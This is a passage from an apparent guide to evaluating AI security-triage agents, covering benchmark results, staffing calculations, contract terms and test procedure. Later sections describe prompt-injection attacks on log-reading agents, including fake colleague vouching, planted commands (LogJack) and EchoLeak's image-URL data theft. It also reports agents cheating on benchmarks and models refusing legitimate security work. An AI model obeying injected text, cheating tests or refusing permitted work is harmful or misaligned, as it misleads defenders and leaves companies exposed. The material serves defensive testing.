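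The paper's combined score also favours the agent. It weights detecting attacks nine times as heavily as rejecting false alarms, on the grounds that a missed attack does more damage than a false alarm. The agent scores 0.94 and the analysts about 0.86. An agent with the same detection rate that rejected only half of the false alarms would still score 0.89 and appear to beat the analysts, although it would overwhelm a real SOC with harmless cases.

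The agent only had CloudTrail, Amazon's log of commands sent to its cloud, which doesn't show what programs do inside a machine. In cases about malicious files, it rejected fewer than half of the false alarms. A company with office laptops and a second cloud provider should expect different results. The team planned to release the benchmark but had not done so when it published the paper in April 2026, so outsiders could not repeat the test. The results are a good reason to try such an agent, but a company can't use them to predict the miss rate on its own network.

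### Why pilots stall

Reports from companies that have installed agents are more mixed than the test results. Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, and Oliver Rochford, co-founder of the company Aunoo AI, collected more than 30 vendor briefings, comments from online forums, and interviews with people who run these tools. According to Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached*, they often found what they call "pilot purgatory", in which a successful trial becomes a small deployment but the agent never moves on to harder work. It gathers evidence and writes summaries while analysts keep making the decisions.

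Vendors' demonstrations use clean data. Chase Theodos, an engineer at C3 Integrated Solutions, said that agents do well when the logs are complete and the attack follows a simple sequence of steps, but that many live incidents are not like that. He considers it especially risky to let agents disable accounts or isolate machines, because they struggle to tell an attack from unusual but legitimate behaviour. Several engineering teams said that a general-purpose model with access to their internal documents did better than vendors' products that lacked this context.

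One forum user ran a language model on 348 known false alarms and one staged attack. The model was right 71% of the time and missed the attack. A single attack can't establish a miss rate, and the user may have set the model up badly. But any buyer could run a larger version of this test before signing a contract.

People with complaints are more likely to post on forums, and Chuvakin's employer sells a competing agent. The two also found deployments that worked. The only security specialist at a US conservation charity replaced an outside monitoring service with an agent at about half the cost, and got deeper investigations. A large European company automated its phishing email triage within weeks and had to reorganise the team. Its security chief said he should have created new positions sooner.

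### Unread alerts and overloaded analysts

An agent doesn't have to be better than an analyst to be worth having. Dropzone cites research which found that organisations receive an average of 2,992 alerts a day and never address 63% of them. If attacks are spread evenly over the alerts, a SOC that leaves 63% of its alerts unread misses 63% of attacks, even if its analysts make no mistakes on the rest. An agent that reads every alert and has a miss rate of 20% would miss less than a third as many.

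In practice, analysts read the most severe alerts first, so the unread ones should contain fewer attacks. They still contain some, and Intezer puts the number at about one attack a week among the low-severity alerts a team never reads. But in a SOC whose analysts already read every alert and miss 10% of attacks, handing triage to the same agent would double the number of missed attacks. A company can't tell which case it is in until it has measured its own share of unread alerts and its miss rate.

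The workload has also grown. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes a surge of attacks in October 2026, after AI tools found flaws in widely used internet software. Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, told Sabin that investigations one consultant used to handle now need teams of five to 20. Samantha Lewis, head of threat intelligence at Armadin, said her team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed attack methods, many of which didn't work. She thinks the number of people needed to keep up is becoming "entirely untenable". Both work for security firms that companies call in for help, so their experience doesn't show how busy an ordinary SOC is, but it does show that a company can't easily solve the problem by hiring more people.

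### How much work an agent saves

7AI's *Start 2026 Strong* quotes a customer, the security chief Mike Baker, who reports an 80% reduction in first-level analysts' time. A worked example, using only assumed numbers, shows how a company might arrive at such a figure and why it may not be able to cut 80% of those analysts' jobs.

A SOC gets 1,000 alerts a day, and an analyst needs 20 minutes for each. The agent closes 800 and escalates 200.

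| | Analysts' hours per day | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No agent, 1,000 alerts at 20 minutes | 333 | |
| Agent, 200 escalated alerts at 20 minutes | 67 | 80% |
| Agent, 200 escalated alerts at 40 minutes | 133 | 60% |
| The same, plus 40 closed alerts rechecked at 20 minutes | 147 | 56% |

The 80% saving holds only if the escalated alerts are as easy to handle as the average alert. They are likely to be harder because the agent has removed the obvious cases, and the analyst also has to check the agent's reasoning. The last row adds a recheck of 5% of the closed alerts. Without it, the company would be unlikely to notice real attacks among the alerts the agent closed.

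With eight-hour shifts, the SOC needs about 42 analysts a day without the agent and 18 with it. If managers planned for the 80% saving, they would keep only eight, and the team would fall more than 70 hours behind every day.

A company can put its own numbers into the formula

saving = 1 − [e × h + (1 − e) × r × c] / t

where e is the share of alerts escalated, h the minutes per escalated alert, r the share of closed alerts rechecked, c the minutes per recheck, and t the minutes per alert before the agent arrived. The result is most sensitive to e and h. If the agent escalated 27% of alerts, about what Amazon's false-escalation rate would produce in a SOC with few attacks, the saving would drop to 42%. The formula leaves out the subscription and the engineers who maintain the agent. It also leaves out the fact that a SOC open day and night needs someone on every shift, however few alerts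 come in.

Whether an agent lets a company cut staff also depends on what share of alerts its analysts read before. Suppose the SOC previously read only 37% of its alerts, which took analysts 123 hours a day. With the agent, every alert gets at least a first look, but analysts now need 147 hours a day, so the company gets much better coverage but can't cut any posts.

### What happens to jobs

Many companies have cut jobs anyway. In a survey by Barracuda, which sells email and network security, 56% of respondents had seen workforce reductions linked to AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike*). The reductions were split evenly between entry-level and higher-level roles. Barracuda asked whether AI had affected security headcount "at all", so the 56% doesn't show how many jobs disappeared. Almost all respondents also reported gaps in their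 teams' skills. In incident response, 69% combined AI or automation with human investigation and decisions.

Other companies use agents to make up for people they can't find. In the Omdia survey that Rapid7 commissioned, 95% said AI was helping with staff shortages. Employers are also creating different jobs. Geller (2026) reports in *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* that a SANS Institute tracker lists hundreds of openings for AI security specialists, some to coordinate AI in SOCs. In the job advertisements counted for D3 Security's *SOC Rebuild Index 2026* (2026), engineering roles outnumbered SOC analyst roles by about three to one, but only seven advertisements, about 1%, named an AI product for SOCs. A single count can't show whether analyst jobs are declining.

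Job cuts don't show that an agent does the work as well as the people it replaced, even where it clearly led to the cuts. The company sees the saving in the next month's payroll, while a missed attack may come to light a year later or not at all. An agent that wrongly closes alerts about real attacks also improves the SOC's usual statistics, because the queue gets shorter and fewer incidents are recorded. The remaining analysts are unlikely to notice, since they see mostly what the agent sends them. Managers may also have cut posts because they expected savings, or blamed AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Merlin Gillespie, technology chief of the security firm Cybanetix, told Help Net Security that where vendors present AI as a way to cut costs, he has seen risk "shifted and massaged rather than removed".

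To show that quality has held up, a company needs to take the same measurements before the analysts leave and again after the change. The most important are the miss rate on staged attacks, the share of alerts nobody reads, and the time from alert to containment.

Cutting entry-level jobs also removes a way for analysts to learn. Junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by working through hundreds of similar alerts, which is the work agents take over. Swimlane, an agentic AI firm with an interest in favourable results (Geller, 2026, *SOC staffers generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*), surveyed 500 SOC staff in the US and UK, all at organisations that already use AI. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents said AI had made their work more satisfying. But about a quarter said it had held back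 their security skills, and they were about as satisfied as those who said it had helped them learn (91% against 92%). A manager who only asks whether staff are satisfied therefore won't find out whether AI is holding back their skills.

More than nine in ten respondents believed they could catch a wrong recommendation from the AI, but Swimlane didn't test whether they could. Even so, their most common worry about expanding the AI's use was that analysts would rely on it too much. Nearly half expected entry-level jobs to become harder to get. If companies stop training juniors, they will eventually run out of people who can check an agent's work. As a partial remedy, juniors could judge the 40 rechecked alerts in the staffing example before seeing the agent's verdict, with a senior colleague reviewing their answers. This would give them practice on cases the company has to recheck anyway,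 though the senior's time would reduce the saving.

### What to put in the contract

Before signing, the buyer has more influence over the vendor than it will have later. Chuvakin told Help Net Security that "50% faster investigations" could mean almost anything. He would prefer a claim that a customer can prove wrong, such as an average of seven minutes to reach a verdict on hijacked accounts in Amazon's cloud. Even that claim needs a miss rate next to it. Sophos' *Where AI in the SOC is actually delivering*, from another security vendor, suggests asking what happens when the AI is wrong. The answer belongs in the contract as well, along with these terms:

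- The vendor supplies the four counts of right and wrong decisions for each type of alert. It states the date, the model version, where the alerts came from and who decided the right answers.
- The buyer may test the agent on its own past incidents and on staged attacks, before purchase and at any time afterwards. It may hire outsiders to do this and show the results to auditors and regulators.
- The vendor and buyer agree a maximum miss rate and a maximum investigation load, measured in the buyer's tests. If the agent exceeds either, the buyer can withhold payment or leave.
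- The vendor gives notice, for example 30 days, before it changes the language model, the agent's instructions or its tools. The buyer can test the new version first and stay on the old one for a set period. For urgent security fixes the notice can be shorter, but the vendor still has to report the change.
- The buyer can export a record of every case, including the searches the agent ran, the evidence it found, its verdict and the version that produced it. Without this record, nobody can work out why the agent closed an alert that turned out to be an attack.
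- The agent can return "undecided" and pass the case to a person, and the vendor does not count such cases as correct.
- If the vendor learns that the agent has missed a type of attack at any customer, it tells all customers within a fixed time, so that they can search their own closed alerts.
- The vendor names the companies that supply its language model and process the buyer's logs, and states whether anyone may train models on them.
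- When the contract ends, the buyer keeps its case records and any rules it wrote for the agent, and the vendor helps with the handover for long enough to hire or retrain analysts.

A small company may not get all of these terms from a large vendor. If so, it should prioritize the right to test and notice of changes, because a test result applies only to the version it tested.

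## Testing the agent on past and staged incidents

A company tests an agent by giving it alerts whose correct verdicts are already known and counting its mistakes. The test runs offline, on stored logs, so a wrong verdict does no damage. It comes before shadow running, in which the agent judges live alerts but its verdicts have no effect. Most of the work is preparing the cases, and carelessly chosen cases can make a poor agent look excellent.

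### Collecting the cases

To test the agent, the company needs both past incidents and staged attacks. Past incidents show how an attack looks in the company's own logs, including where the logs have gaps. But most companies have only a few, all of them attacks that somebody noticed. Testers can add to these by carrying out known techniques, such as stealing a saved password or copying files to an outside server, on machines set aside for the test, with the usual logging running. They can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by purpose, to check that they have covered every stage of an intrusion.

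The test also needs harmless alerts. The company should draw these at random from its ordinary queue, because the false alarms that analysts remember are rarely typical.

The number of attacks a company needs to test depends on the miss rate it wants to show. If an agent misses a share p of all attacks, the chance that it catches n separate attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the agent catches all n attacks, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the agent's miss rate is at most about 3/n.

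| Attacks tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show a miss rate under 1%, a company needs to test the agent on about 300 attacks with no misses. If the agent misses one, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of attacks tested, and the company needs about 475 attacks.

The attacks in the test have to be distinct. Three hundred alerts from one round of password guessing count as one attack, since an agent that recognises the first alert will probably recognise the rest. The result applies only to the kinds of attack in the test.

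Few companies can stage 300 distinct attacks, but a small test can still expose a bad agent. An agent that misses 40% of attacks has less than a 1% chance of catching ten in a row. A company that can stage only 60 attacks should run them and record that even a perfect score is not enough to claim a miss rate below 5%.

### Establishing the right answers

When testers stage an attack, they can use their record of what they did and when to identify the alerts that belong to it. Tsegai and colleagues labelled the alerts in their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, this way and counted every alert that matched no attack step as harmless. That assumption is reasonable in a laboratory, but in a company's logs an unmatched alert could come from an intruder nobody has found.

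Reusing the verdicts in the ticket system to grade the agent on past alerts is easy, but the analysts may have been wrong. CrowdStrike's agreement rate has the same weakness.

It is better to have two analysts reinvestigate each sampled alert without seeing the old verdict or each other's. They need more time than triage normally allows and should be able to check facts with system owners, such as whether an administrator really ran a certain script. A third analyst settles disagreements. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company should leave the case out of the score and report how many it left out. For confirmed incidents, the final incident report is the best source, since it includes facts that came out weeks later.

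Some alerts may be impossible to judge from their own text. In ALERT-BENCH, three of the 225 attack alerts came from log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number.

### Hiding the answers from the agent

Old tickets, analysts' comments and blocklist entries added after an incident can all reveal the answer. Testers should therefore remove this material and give the agent a copy of the logs that ends when it would have had to decide. If the incident became public, they should also turn off web search.

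Agents exploit such leaks. CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* cites a finding by Dreadnode, an AI security firm, that more than a third of the passes on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, involved cheating. For instance, models looked up published accounts of attacks or worked out answers from data about the test system.

A model may also have seen the answers in training. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on an investigation exercise that Splunk, which sells a SIEM, published in 2017. Its 31 scored questions concern a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result with the logs, earning 93.9% of the points. Without logs or tools, it earned 50.0% and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4% with the logs and 14.6% without them, so most of its score must have come from investigating.

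A company can run the same check by giving the agent the alerts but no access to logs. If the agent gets nearly as many verdicts right without the logs as it does with them, either the answers have leaked or the cases are too easy to test how well it investigates. Answers are least likely to have leaked for unpublished incidents and newly staged attacks.

### Running and scoring the test

The agent should start with only the alert and search a working SIEM for the relevant logs itself, because finding them is the hardest part of its job. The agent's account should be read-only, and the test system should record any containment command without carrying it out.

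Each case needs several runs, because language models can give different answers to the same input. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) ran two models three times on the same investigations, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. The results still varied, and GPT-4o's varied more on harder cases. One wrong command early in an investigation could change the outcome. Three runs per case are a sensible minimum. Their average gives the miss rate, and the cases where the verdict changes are the ones to read first. Extra runs don't increase the number of distinct attacks tested.

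The company then counts the four kinds of right and wrong decision for each type of attack and compares the counts with limits it set before the test. It should count whole attacks as well as alerts. An attack counts as caught if at least one of its alerts reached a person early enough to limit the damage.

Refusals count as failures unless the agent passes the case to a person. Some models refuse security work because it resembles hacking. Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, to get GPT-5 to complete all their scenarios.

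The scores don't show why the agent failed, so someone has to read its traces, which record every search it ran and what came back. The reviewer should start with every missed attack and then take a random sample of correct verdicts, because an agent can reach the right verdict without evidence. The trace has to show whether a search found nothing or failed with an error.

### Retesting after changes

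The company should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, the instructions or the tools, and whenever it changes its own log sources or detection rules. Results can shift even when the model's name stays the same. Kassianik and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the Splunk exercise before and after OpenAI verified their account in July 2026. Its score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, and the scores of two related models fell by 14 and 12 points. The researchers could not tell whether the verification, a change on OpenAI's servers or something else caused the drops. Running a small set of cases every month would help a company notice such a drop.

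A fixed set of cases makes results comparable over time, but it loses value once engineers have tuned the agent to it. Each retest should therefore include some new attacks that the company hasn't shown the vendor.

### Five ways to organise an investigation

ALERT-BENCH, published in October 2026, follows most of this procedure, although each agent judged each alert only once. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which produced 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agents received the alerts one at a time and could look up related alerts, follow a user or address through the logs, count alerts, and search for unusual spikes.

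All the agents used GPT-4.1 and the same search tools, but they organised the investigation differently. The paper reports some of the counts below, and the rest follow from its other scores.

| Method | How the agent investigates | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
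| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result, up to five | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and cost the least, at 1.6 cents per alert. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text and did worst. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were caught by at least one of the five agents, so most of the misses were avoidable with the same model and logs.

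### Why the agents missed attacks

The traces of all 6,235 investigations show three recurring problems. One is that the agents often treated an empty search as a sign of safety. The ReAct agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. About a third of the wrongly closed attack alerts (211 of 602) followed an investigation that found no records at all. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or too short a period. Some attacks probably leave little to find, though, so the empty searches may not have caused all of these misses.

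This habit is hard to spot from overall accuracy, because it usually gives the right answer. Investigations without any records also led to 937 correct closures of harmless alerts.

The agents became less accurate when they reviewed their own work. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, which cut the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67. In both methods, the model can still see its earlier reasoning when it reviews its verdict. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had found no new record and was only reinterpreting what it already had. If a vendor says that its agent double-checks its work, a buyer should ask how many verdicts the check corrected and how many it made wrong.

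The agents also investigated no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, although closing is the riskier decision. The average number of searches differed by at most 25% between the two decisions. Four of the five agents ran fewer searches that returned records before closing than before escalating. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 such searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

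### A redesign with a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent called AIDA to address these problems. It divides the work among three roles, each played by the same model with different instructions:

1. The Strategist makes up to five searches and commits to a verdict, citing its evidence. Ordinary program code runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
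2. The Adversary sees the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and for missing evidence that could change the verdict.
3. The Judge weighs both sides. It either decides or names the missing evidence and orders another round, up to a total of three. To close an alert, it needs evidence that the activity was harmless or a search complete enough to justify closing.

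In one case, a user had logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist was 95% confident that this was an attack, because the logins came too fast for a person. The Adversary pointed out that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 230 alerts, 18.4% of the total, and 12 of those were harmless. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

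The challenger and the judge cut false escalations from 43 to 12, but they do not explain the fall in missed attacks. The judge overruled the strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the strategist had wanted to escalate. Without these reversals, AIDA would have missed the same seven attack alerts. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the strategist alone missed 4 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, and processed less than a fifth as much text.

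The Strategist's instructions are a more likely explanation. They state that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm and that an empty search is not evidence of safety. They also say that for scanning, where an attacker probes a system for weak points, the alert's text may be the only sign of an attack. That advice suits this test well, because nearly all the attack alerts in it came from scanning. The team also tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days. It isn't clear how much the five older methods would improve with the same instructions.

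An easy step for a company is to check what its agent's instructions say about searches that return nothing and about the harm of missing an incident. If false escalations are the problem, a separate reviewer is worth adding.

### How far the 3.1% applies

AIDA missed only three of the 220 alerts from scanning of the company's website, but it missed four of the other five attack alerts: all three from a scan of network services and one of the two that showed the attacker gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they include the most serious ones in the test. The overall miss rate of 3.1% therefore mainly reflects web scanning and provides very little evidence about intruders who are already inside. The test is also small by the 3/n rule, because its 225 attack alerts come from a handful of distinct attack steps.

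A second scenario had more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft, but only 20 attack alerts. AIDA missed one and wrongly escalated two harmless alerts. In the missed case, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once and found only the original alert. All three roles agreed to close that alert. A reviewer that sees only the evidence the first agent collected can easily overlook the same gap. Both scenarios come from one research data set, so neither shows how AIDA would perform in a working company.

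The five older methods might also do much better with a current model than with GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. AIDA's own results changed greatly with the model. On the 300-alert set, Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that a company can run on its own server, matched GPT-4.1. GPT-OSS 120B, which is more than ten times as large, missed 39% of attack alerts, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 91%. A company that copies the design but uses another model has to measure the miss rate again.

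### What analysts see when attacks are rare

AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts (about 1.2%), but its precision would fall sharply in a SOC where attacks are rarer than in the test. At the same error rates, a SOC with 100 attack alerts among 100,000 would get about 1,170 false escalations and at most 100 correct ones.

| | Alerts | Escalated | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 97 | 3 |
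| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,173 | 98,727 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,270 | 98,730 |

Only 97 of the 1,270 escalated alerts would be attacks, a precision of 7.6%, compared with 95% in the test. A company can repeat the calculation with its own figures:

precision = a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f]

where a is the share of alerts that are attacks, m the miss rate and f the false-escalation rate.

This would still be a very useful agent. If the SOC received 1,000 alerts a day, analysts would have about 13 to investigate, and one of them would usually be real. But with about twelve false alarms for every attack, analysts might start to expect every escalation to be harmless.

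The false-escalation rate may also be higher in practice. Three detection rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts in ALERT-BENCH, and a company's false alarms are likely to be more varied. At a rate of 5%, analysts would get about 5,100 escalations, and fewer than 2% of them would be attacks. The test therefore needs many ordinary alerts as well as many attacks.

### Other benchmarks and newer models

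*ExCyTIn-Bench* shows how much models have improved since GPT-4.1. To build it, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected 57 tables of logs. In each of the 589 test questions, the agent starts from one alert and has to find a fact several steps away, such as the identifier of an account that received a phishing email. It has to work out how the tables are related and query them itself.

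A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer earns partial credit if it contains intermediate findings. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.338, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606. These averages include partial credit, so they are not the share of questions answered correctly. When Wu and colleagues removed the alerts from the database, leaving only the raw logs, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. The agents evidently benefit from a SOC's existing detection rules.

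SIABench, the benchmark by Jajodia and colleagues, tests deeper investigation and triage separately. The investigation part has 25 incidents from training sites for analysts, with 229 questions about network traffic, computer memory and malicious files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident correctly, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 did so in 5. Later questions often depend on earlier ones, so one mistake can lead to wrong answers in the rest of an investigation.

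Test questions can also reveal part of the answer. Asking for the address behind a port scan tells the agent that there was a scan, so the researchers rewrote the question to ask whether there was any evidence of one. A company that writes its own test questions should do the same.

In SIABench's triage part, GPT-5 judged 98% of 100 alerts correctly in one data set and 97% of 35 in another. Across both, it missed 3 of 55 attacks and raised no false alarms. These results are far better than those in ALERT-BENCH, partly because GPT-5 is a stronger model and partly because the task was easier. Each alert came with a recording of about 10,000 network packets, so the agent didn't have to search a whole company's logs for evidence. GPT-5 caught four of the five attacks in the second data set, but five is too few to show how reliably it detects attacks.

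*CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests knowledge and reasoning. According to SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, it consists of multiple-choice questions about 45 threat reports and about logs of malicious programs running in an isolated environment. A model that does well can interpret evidence it is given. Companies can't use the score to predict a miss rate, because the model never has to search for evidence or decide when to close an alert.

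The Splunk exercise tested models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9%, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1%, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 87.1%. A larger budget did not reliably help. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the budget of DeepSeek v4 Flash, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Even on the smaller budget, it made over 4,400 tool calls, while Claude Opus 4.8 made about 600. For most questions, the agents received the answers to earlier ones, so the exercise was closer to continuing an investigation than to starting one.

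### The benchmark where the best model found 3.8%

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) reports by far the lowest scores. In April 2026 the team gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no alert to start from. The logs contained real attack techniques that other researchers had recorded. The team shifted the times and disguised the names to make the answers harder to recognise. The agents had to search the database and submit the exact time of every malicious event.

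Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correctly flagging an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every tactic, which is ATT&CK's term for an attacker's purpose, such as stealing passwords. Opus 4.6 reached that level for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models didn't reach it for any.

News reports gave a very different number for the same model. Security Today (2026) wrote that it detected an average of 46% of attack evidence per tactic. These reports cover a later round with 11 models. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Opus 4.6 had a "coverage score" of 0.46 in that round but found only 4.49% of the flags. Both figures can be right if some attack steps leave far more log records than others. For example, an agent might find half of the records for most tactics but few of the thousands left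 by one step. It would then have high coverage but a tiny share of all flags. The coverage score is probably more useful to a responder, since one good lead can expose an intruder.

The test conditions also kept scores down. Each agent could make only 50 queries, and according to Black Hat MEA, some stopped early because they assessed the task as complete. The models ran in a simple ReAct loop, according to Simbian's announcement. Simbian, which developed the benchmark, sells a security agent that adds its own software to such models. Kumar is its founder and chief executive. SecurityBrief quotes the company as saying that its product reaches 95% accuracy at customers, without saying how it measured this. A low score for models without added software helps Simbian's sales, though the score may still be accurate.

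| Test by | The agent starts with | It must produce | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajodia and colleagues, triage part | An alert and a matching network recording | A verdict | 98% correct (GPT-5) |
| Tsegai and colleagues | An alert and a searchable SIEM | A verdict | 3.1% of attack alerts missed (AIDA with GPT-4.1) |
| Kassianik and colleagues | A question, often with earlier answers, and a searchable SIEM | A fact | 93.9% of points (Claude Opus 4.8) |
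| Wu and colleagues | A question based on an alert, and 57 log tables | A fact | 0.606 points (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Chona and colleagues | Raw logs | The time of every malicious event | 3.8% of events (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Much of the gap between 98% and 3.8% comes from how much help the agent gets and what counts as success. An alert gives the agent a place to look, and a yes-or-no verdict can be right even if the agent has found only one of a hundred traces. Differences between models can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-5 got the best result in the first test but found only about 2% of the flags in Simbian's test.

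The 3.8% figure is therefore a poor guide for a company that wants an agent to triage alerts. It is more relevant to a company that wants an agent to hunt for intruders that detection rules have missed. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.6, so such a company should run a similar test on a current one, using its own logs and the vendor's complete product.

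## Testing the agent against attackers who can write to its inputs

The tests described so far measure how often an agent misses attacks by people who don't try to mislead it. Real attackers may guess that an agent reads the company's logs, and they can write some of what it reads. In a prompt injection, someone places text in this material to change what the agent does. A company has to test for this separately, because an agent that catches nearly every ordinary attack may still be easy to deceive.

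### Why security agents are exposed

A security agent reads hostile text every day, while an office assistant comes across it only occasionally. When someone probes a company's web server, the server logs the web address they requested and their user-agent string (the text a browser uses to identify itself), and the sender can set both to anything. Attackers also choose the usernames they try, the text of their emails and the names of the files they attach. An intruder already inside the company's systems can choose program names and command lines, and one who has stolen an employee's account can comment on tickets or enter a reason for using emergency access.

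Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single web request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it. The company can't simply drop the fields that attackers can write to, because they often hold the best evidence. In the password case, malformed web requests were part of the evidence of an intruder.

### Commands and false explanations

An attacker can inject a command telling the agent to close the alert or run a program, for example. An attacker can also plant a false explanation, describing hostile activity as something legitimate, such as approved maintenance or a routine test, without giving the agent any instruction.

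Companies often defend against commands that attackers put in an agent's inputs with a filter that looks for text addressed to the model. They can also label log fields as untrusted and instruct the model never to obey them. Neither defence stops a false explanation, because it contains no command, and an agent can believe text that it treats purely as data. A filter that removed such explanations would also remove information the agent needs to close harmless alerts, because honest administrators write the same kind of sentence in the same fields every day. To find out that an explanation is false, the agent has to compare it with a record the attacker can't change, such as the list of approved maintenance work.

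Some injected text falls between the two, and Pandey and Bhujang found this kind the most effective. For each test, they generated 200 artificial log entries, added text to the 120 malicious ones, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the entries. Plain commands to ignore its instructions never made the model label a malicious entry benign. Text that posed as a security colleague vouching for the entry succeeded for 68% of the malicious entries. Telling the model that the fields were untrusted cut this to 15%. Adding a keyword filter to that warning did not reduce it further (the rate was 22%, a difference that could be due to chance).

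Summaries were easier to manipulate than verdicts. Text that imitated the log system's layout and an official conclusion spoiled 96% of summaries without defences, and 27% to 75% with them. In the undefended summaries, the model left the attack out or played it down but never labelled it benign, so a company that checks only verdicts would miss the problem. The model is old and the logs are artificial, so the percentages won't apply to a current product, but testers should try the same kinds of text.

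### When the agent can run commands

Injection does more damage if the agent can act. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems. He planted 32 commands, some disguised as documented repairs, in realistic logs and ran each case five times. His test system intercepted the commands, so none took effect.

When the agents had permission to fix problems, they issued the planted command word for word in anywhere from 0% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86% (Llama 3.3 70B). When Shah told them only to investigate and report, seven of the eight models issued the command in fewer than 2% of runs, but Llama still did in 30%. Telling an agent not to act therefore helps a lot with most models but can't replace a technical block.

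Recognising an injection didn't always prevent harm. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the planted text in 128 of 160 runs but still issued the planted command in 14 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a command and then issued the rest.

Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. A vendor's test of its filter on bare text is therefore weak evidence of how the filter performs on log entries. The agents tested were repair agents, and a SOC agent that can only read logs and close alerts could not do the same damage.

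### EchoLeak, a flaw in a deployed assistant

Researchers have also found injection flaws in products that companies were already using. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email. Its wording resembled an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's injection filter let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the hidden request. It put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, without a click, and this sent the data to the attacker through a Microsoft service that the program trusted.

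Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and knew of no attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

The same paper describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own network logs might not have recorded the theft. A company testing a cloud-based agent should therefore have its test attacks send data to a server it controls, and check what arrives. Agents that triage phishing reports need this test most, because their job is to read attackers' emails.

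### Canale's simulated company

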